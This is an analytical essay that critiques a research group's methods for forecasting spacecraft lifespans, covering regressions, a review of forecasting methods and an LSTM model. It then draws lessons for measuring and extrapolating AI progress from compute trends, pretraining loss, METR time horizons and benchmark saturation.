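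They conclude that government funding "has a significant impact" on lifespan. The regression shows an association, which could arise in several ways without money making spacecraft more durable. The measure is the longest lifespan in each launch year, and the longest of ten lifespans will usually exceed the longest of two. If a bigger budget pays for more launches, the longest lifespan will usually rise even if each craft is no better. Money can also pay for more distant destinations, or for staff to keep operating an old probe that the agency would otherwise switch off. NASA's budget also climbed steeply in the years after its founding in 1958, just when engineers were getting past their earliest failures.

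The group's later work makes the causal reading even less convincing. Tsai and Berleant compared 15 combinations of funding variables in a regression that also included launch date, mass, destination and other features. They used cross-validation, fitting the model to four-fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every part had served as the test. The error was lowest, at 1.76 doublings, when national defence research was the only funding variable, and second highest, at 2.34, when NASA's budget was. Defence research doesn't pay for most planetary probes, so these variables may mainly be identifying different periods of history.

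Tsai and colleagues nevertheless extended their curves to 2030 under budgets that grow or shrink by 5% a year. Once the moving average has caught up, their coefficients imply that lifespans double every 6.4 years if budgets grow and every 50 years if they shrink. Nearly all of that difference comes from the budget coefficient, which is uncertain.

Uncertainty about how long the Voyagers will last matters much less. Based on a NASA estimate, Tsai and colleagues assumed that both would stop in 2025, after 48 years. In March 2025, NASA was switching off instruments to save power and expected that both could keep going into the 2030s. If they last until 2030, their lifespans will be 53 years. That is 0.14 doublings more than assumed, and the model's typical error is over two doublings.

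### No winner among the published methods

Even if the group's own tests were limited, other researchers might already have shown which methods work. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, the group searched two databases in October 2022 and found 5,498 records. They read 327 articles in full and kept the 25 that described their data and methods and tested forecasts on held-out data. The group's own budget paper would not have qualified because it did not test its forecasts on held-out data.

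Growth curves, such as exponentials and S-curves, and time-series methods such as ARIMA remained popular. Hybrids that combine machine learning with other techniques were newer, and the reviewers thought it too early to say whether hybrids were better. When Tsai and Berleant updated the search to the end of 2024, they found 1,143 more records, read 41 articles and kept three.

Two of the three papers compared forecasting methods directly. Glavackij and colleagues forecast the monthly number of preprints in 148 technical fields. Recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, were the most accurate, especially for young technologies, and ARIMA was more dependable than S-curves. Zhang and colleagues forecast patent counts in aircraft assembly. For most of the technologies they tested, the best method was to split each series into simpler components, forecast each component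 with a recurrent network and add up the results. Both papers forecast how much researchers publish or patent rather than how well the technology performs.

Tsai and Berleant say that studies of hybrid methods consistently report better accuracy than single methods, but they don't treat this as proof that hybrids are better in general, because the best method depends on the data and the field. Studies also differ in the technologies they cover, the measures they use and how far ahead they forecast, so their errors can't be combined into one ranking. Researchers who propose a new method also usually choose which methods to compare it with, so the comparison may favor the new one.

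Machine learning has overtaken growth curves as the most used class in the updated review, with 35.3% of method uses against 34.1%, but this lead is an artefact of how uses were counted. The three new articles added 13 uses, 11 of them machine learning, and eight of those 11 were variants that Zhang and colleagues tested in a single article. The machine-learning total of 30 also includes nine uses of linear regression. If those were a separate class, growth curves would lead by 29 to 21.

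### A neural network for spacecraft

The most elaborate model comes from Tsai's doctoral work, Tsai (2024), in *Modeling Advancement in Spacefaring Through Deep Learning*, which Tsai and Berleant developed into their December 2025 paper. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a recurrent network with a store of numbers that it updates at each step:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

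The network calculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current input and its own previous output. The network keeps old information when f is near 1 and discards it when f is near 0. A third value controls how much of the memory goes into the output. During training, the network adjusts the weights behind these calculations to reduce its prediction errors.

Only 140 of the 177 spacecraft had known lifespans, which is very little data for a neural network. Tsai and Berleant trained two networks in sequence, following the group's STETI method for converting between end dates and launch dates. They trained the first to predict lifespans from failure dates, and the second to reproduce the first network's predictions from launch dates. They built one version that used only dates and another that also used NASA's budget, federal research spending, launch mass, destination, type of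 contact and country of manufacture.

They describe the result as an LSTM combined with an augmented Moore's law, but it retains little of Moore's law. The networks predict the logarithm of lifespan, as a fitted exponential does, but their predictions don't have to grow exponentially, and the model doesn't produce an explicit doubling time.

The second network's best test errors were 1.57 with dates alone and 0.94 with the added variables. These figures measure how closely it copied the first network. Against actual lifespans, the errors are much larger. Howell's hold-out results are the nearest thing to a score for a plain exponential:

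| Model | RMS error, in doublings | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Howell, trend with simplest ARIMA term | 1.69 | 3.2 |
| Howell, with best five-launch model | 1.63 | 3.1 |
| LSTM, dates only | 2.62 | 6.1 |
| LSTM, with added variables | 2.06 | 4.2 |

The two projects tested their models on different spacecraft, so the table doesn't prove that the simpler models are better. But the group has also published no evidence that the neural network beats a fitted exponential. The added variables improved the LSTM, which is plausible because a probe's destination is a strong indicator of how long it is likely to operate.

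Tsai and Berleant's main baseline was a regression with the same kinds of added variables, fitted to launches from 1959 to 1999. They report, with a graph, that the LSTM had the lower error on the test data. The regression's cross-validated error of 1.76 is lower than the LSTM's 2.06, but it was measured on older craft, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which model forecasts better.

The test also favoured the LSTM. Tsai and Berleant describe an automatic search that chose the network's settings to minimise error on the test data, and they picked the data split and batch size by test error too, so the test craft were not really unseen. The best model's split left only about 21 test craft, the most recently launched of those that had already failed. Because this left out recent craft that were still working, the test lifespans were unusually short, and a model that predicts lifespans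 that are too short could score well.

The first network may have a more serious problem. Tsai and Berleant describe each training example as containing the dates and lifespans of several craft, including the one whose lifespan the network has to predict. If their program works this way, the network can output that lifespan as its prediction. This would explain why its error is only 0.19 doublings, or about 14%, which is very small for a prediction from dates alone. It would also defeat the purpose of STETI, because the second network would learn from launch dates paired with nearly the true lifespans of failed craft, which are the biased data the method was meant to avoid.

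The settings of the best model also cast doubt on the need for a memory. The search could give the network up to ten consecutive launches at a time, but it chose one, along with two years of funding data. With one launch there is no sequence of spacecraft to remember. This agrees with Howell's finding that the previous craft's deviation from the trend is almost useless for predicting the next. (The learning rate printed for this model, 0.1214, is 12 times the upper limit of the stated search range, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.)

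Unlike Howell's models, the LSTM gives no range around its predictions, and Tsai and Berleant list probabilistic forecasts as future work. They also tested how changing a single feature affects the predictions, starting from HAKUTO-R M1, a 1,000-kilogram Japanese lunar lander launched in December 2022. When they raised the launch mass from 1 kilogram to 50,000 and kept everything else the same, the predicted lifespan fell. They think this is because the heaviest craft flew early in the space age, when lifespans were short. The network had picked up a historical coincidence, so engineers can't use this result to decide how heavy to make a lander that lasts longer.

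## What does the work imply for forecasting AI-relevant technology?

The group's papers have little to do with AI progress. Howell lists uncontrolled AI among the risks that justify technology foresight, but doesn't endorse any scenario. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* covers other researchers' studies of AI patents, processors and quantum computing. The processor study forecasts transistor counts, which relate to an input to AI, and patent counts measure activity rather than what AI systems can do.

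Berleant's CV lists work on AI, including papers on how well image classifiers work on corrupted images and on systems that answer questions about images. But no title on it mentions a trend fitted to AI performance or a date by which AI will reach some level. The group has therefore not made the comparisons below between spacecraft and AI, which are inferences from its work.

### The proxy decides the answer

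Progress in space exploration looked stalled when measured by launch mass but exponential when measured by spacecraft lifespan. Measures of AI computing capacity also grow at different rates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also reports that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is also 3.3-fold a year. Its *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year. The 2.5-fold rate is the relevant one for a chip maker planning production, and the 4.6-fold rate is relevant to somebody asking how many agents the world can run.

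None of these figures measures what a model can do. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score comes closer, but it falls whenever chips or software gets cheaper, even if the best model hasn't improved.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts:

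loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is 1.39.

By this measure OpenAI stood almost still for nearly three years. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up over the same period in three of four measures:

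- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time

They sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The pattern reversed in 2026. Techkoll's Swedish news item *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. Someone who tracked only loss would have thought in 2025 that OpenAI had stalled, and someone who tracked only the ECI would have missed the change in pretraining a year later.

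Part of the reason is that developers train models further after pretraining, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. METR researchers also hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output.

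Berleant's group looked for a variable that showed a useful trend, and AI benchmarks involve a similar selection. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, making the tasks easy to score and to train on. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, although Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

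METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Counting all of those changes as finished work would overstate what AI can do, a bit like measuring a satellite's working life up to its re-entry into the atmosphere when it died earlier.

### One trend that slowed and one that sped up

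In 2023, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. A forecaster who extended that rate for two years would have predicted 36-fold growth. At the later rate of 2.5-fold a year, two years of growth would be 6.25-fold, so the forecast would have been almost six times too high. A three-year forecast would have been about 14 times too high.

The sixfold rate described a real surge, which Epoch AI links to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's H100 chip. But the rate came from a short period at the start of a boom, much as the Space Race curves cover little besides the early years of two space programmes. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

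The same forecaster would have been wrong in the other direction about pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

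The sevenfold figure is sensitive to small changes in the old slope, which was close to zero. If that slope had been 0.039 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be four. Techkoll reports METR's own range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

The measurements may also be misleading because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, they understate the early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. The blog expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

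### What happens when effort changes

A less dramatic explanation for the bend is that OpenAI changed what it was working on. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. gw doesn't claim certainty but calls this the hypothesis to beat. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and its fall sped up less clearly, as one would expect if the flat stretch was peculiar to OpenAI. In that case, the steep slope may last only until OpenAI has caught up.

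Time was standing in for effort here, as it may have done for spacecraft when NASA's budget was growing. The group's budget equation shows why this is hard to detect in advance. Suppose AI performance A follows the same form, with S now standing for AI spending:

log₂ A = α + β₁t + β₂ log₂ S

If spending grows at a steady rate, then log₂ S = s₀ + gt, and substituting gives

log₂ A = (α + β₂s₀) + (β₁ + β₂g)t

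Data from years of steady spending growth can be used to estimate only the combined slope, β₁ + β₂g. If spending stops growing, the slope falls to β₁, which no amount of that data can be used to estimate separately. Even though NASA's budget both rose and fell, the group's estimate of its effect was very imprecise.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Three more years of fourfold growth would take its annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion. Large technology companies are already near the limit of what they can fund from their operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third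 quarter of 2026. Past that point, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings.

If each dollar bought 40% more computing power every year (a made-up figure), 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales would require spending to grow about 1.8-fold a year. If spending levelled off, growth would drop to 1.4-fold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about two years.

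Effort can also rise faster than spending if AI does more of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and is 1.4-fold when other laboratories' models are included.

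In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the same break. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a one-off change of method gives a steeper line that then stays straight, whereas AI assistance could keep making the line steeper as the assistants improve.

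### When a measure stops working

A benchmark score can flatten while ability keeps rising. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI models the chance that a system answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. Take a = 1 and b = 0. When ability rises from 0 to 4, the chance of a correct answer goes from 50% to 98.2%. When it rises from 4 to 8, the chance goes from 98.2% to 99.97%. The second gain in ability is just as large, but the score hardly moves.

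Task length has the same weakness. METR (2026) acknowledged that even the task suite it released in January had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. When a model completes nearly every task, researchers know only that its limit lies beyond those tasks, just as they know only a minimum lifespan for a spacecraft that is still working. They can wait for the spacecraft to fail, but they have to build harder tasks to find the model's limit.

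Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Errors in the human task times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon H is wrong by the same factor c, then log₂(cH) = log₂ c + log₂ H, so the trend line moves up or down but keeps the same slope. A factor of 2.3 is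 1.2 doublings, so with a seven-month doubling time it would move the forecast date for any given task length by about eight months.

An error that grew with task length would change the slope. If the people METR assigned to harder tasks were more skilled, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

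### The case for extrapolating anyway

Critics can check an extrapolation. Howell and colleagues could discover that their satellite curve was internally inconsistent because they had written down an equation, and ErnestScribbler could test METR's doubling time because METR had published a method. A mere feeling that AI is moving quickly cannot be tested this way, because it includes no growth rate or dated prediction.

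Extrapolation has also done well over short periods. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares new models with METR's prediction that task length would double every seven months. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original plot, which would mean eightfold growth in a year instead of 3.3-fold. The models o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached the predicted lengths one to three months early, which puts their task lengths about 10% to 35% above the seven-month forecast. That is a small error for such a simple curve, though all four models came out in 2025, the year METR published the prediction. CivAI doesn't compare the curve with anyone's intuitive forecast, so the result can't show whether extrapolation is better than intuition.

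Epoch AI's April 2026 study is a more demanding test than most of those Berleant's group ran. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier observations and tested it on the later ones, then added one observation to the fitted data and repeated the process. Its main forecasts were six months ahead. For the three measures that sped up, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did about as well, so the results don't establish a growth rate, and curves that agree over six months can differ widely after five years.

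The winning model also benefited from hindsight. By April 2026, it was clear that reasoning models had changed the trend, so it was natural to fit a separate line to them. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have done this because there were no reasoning models yet.
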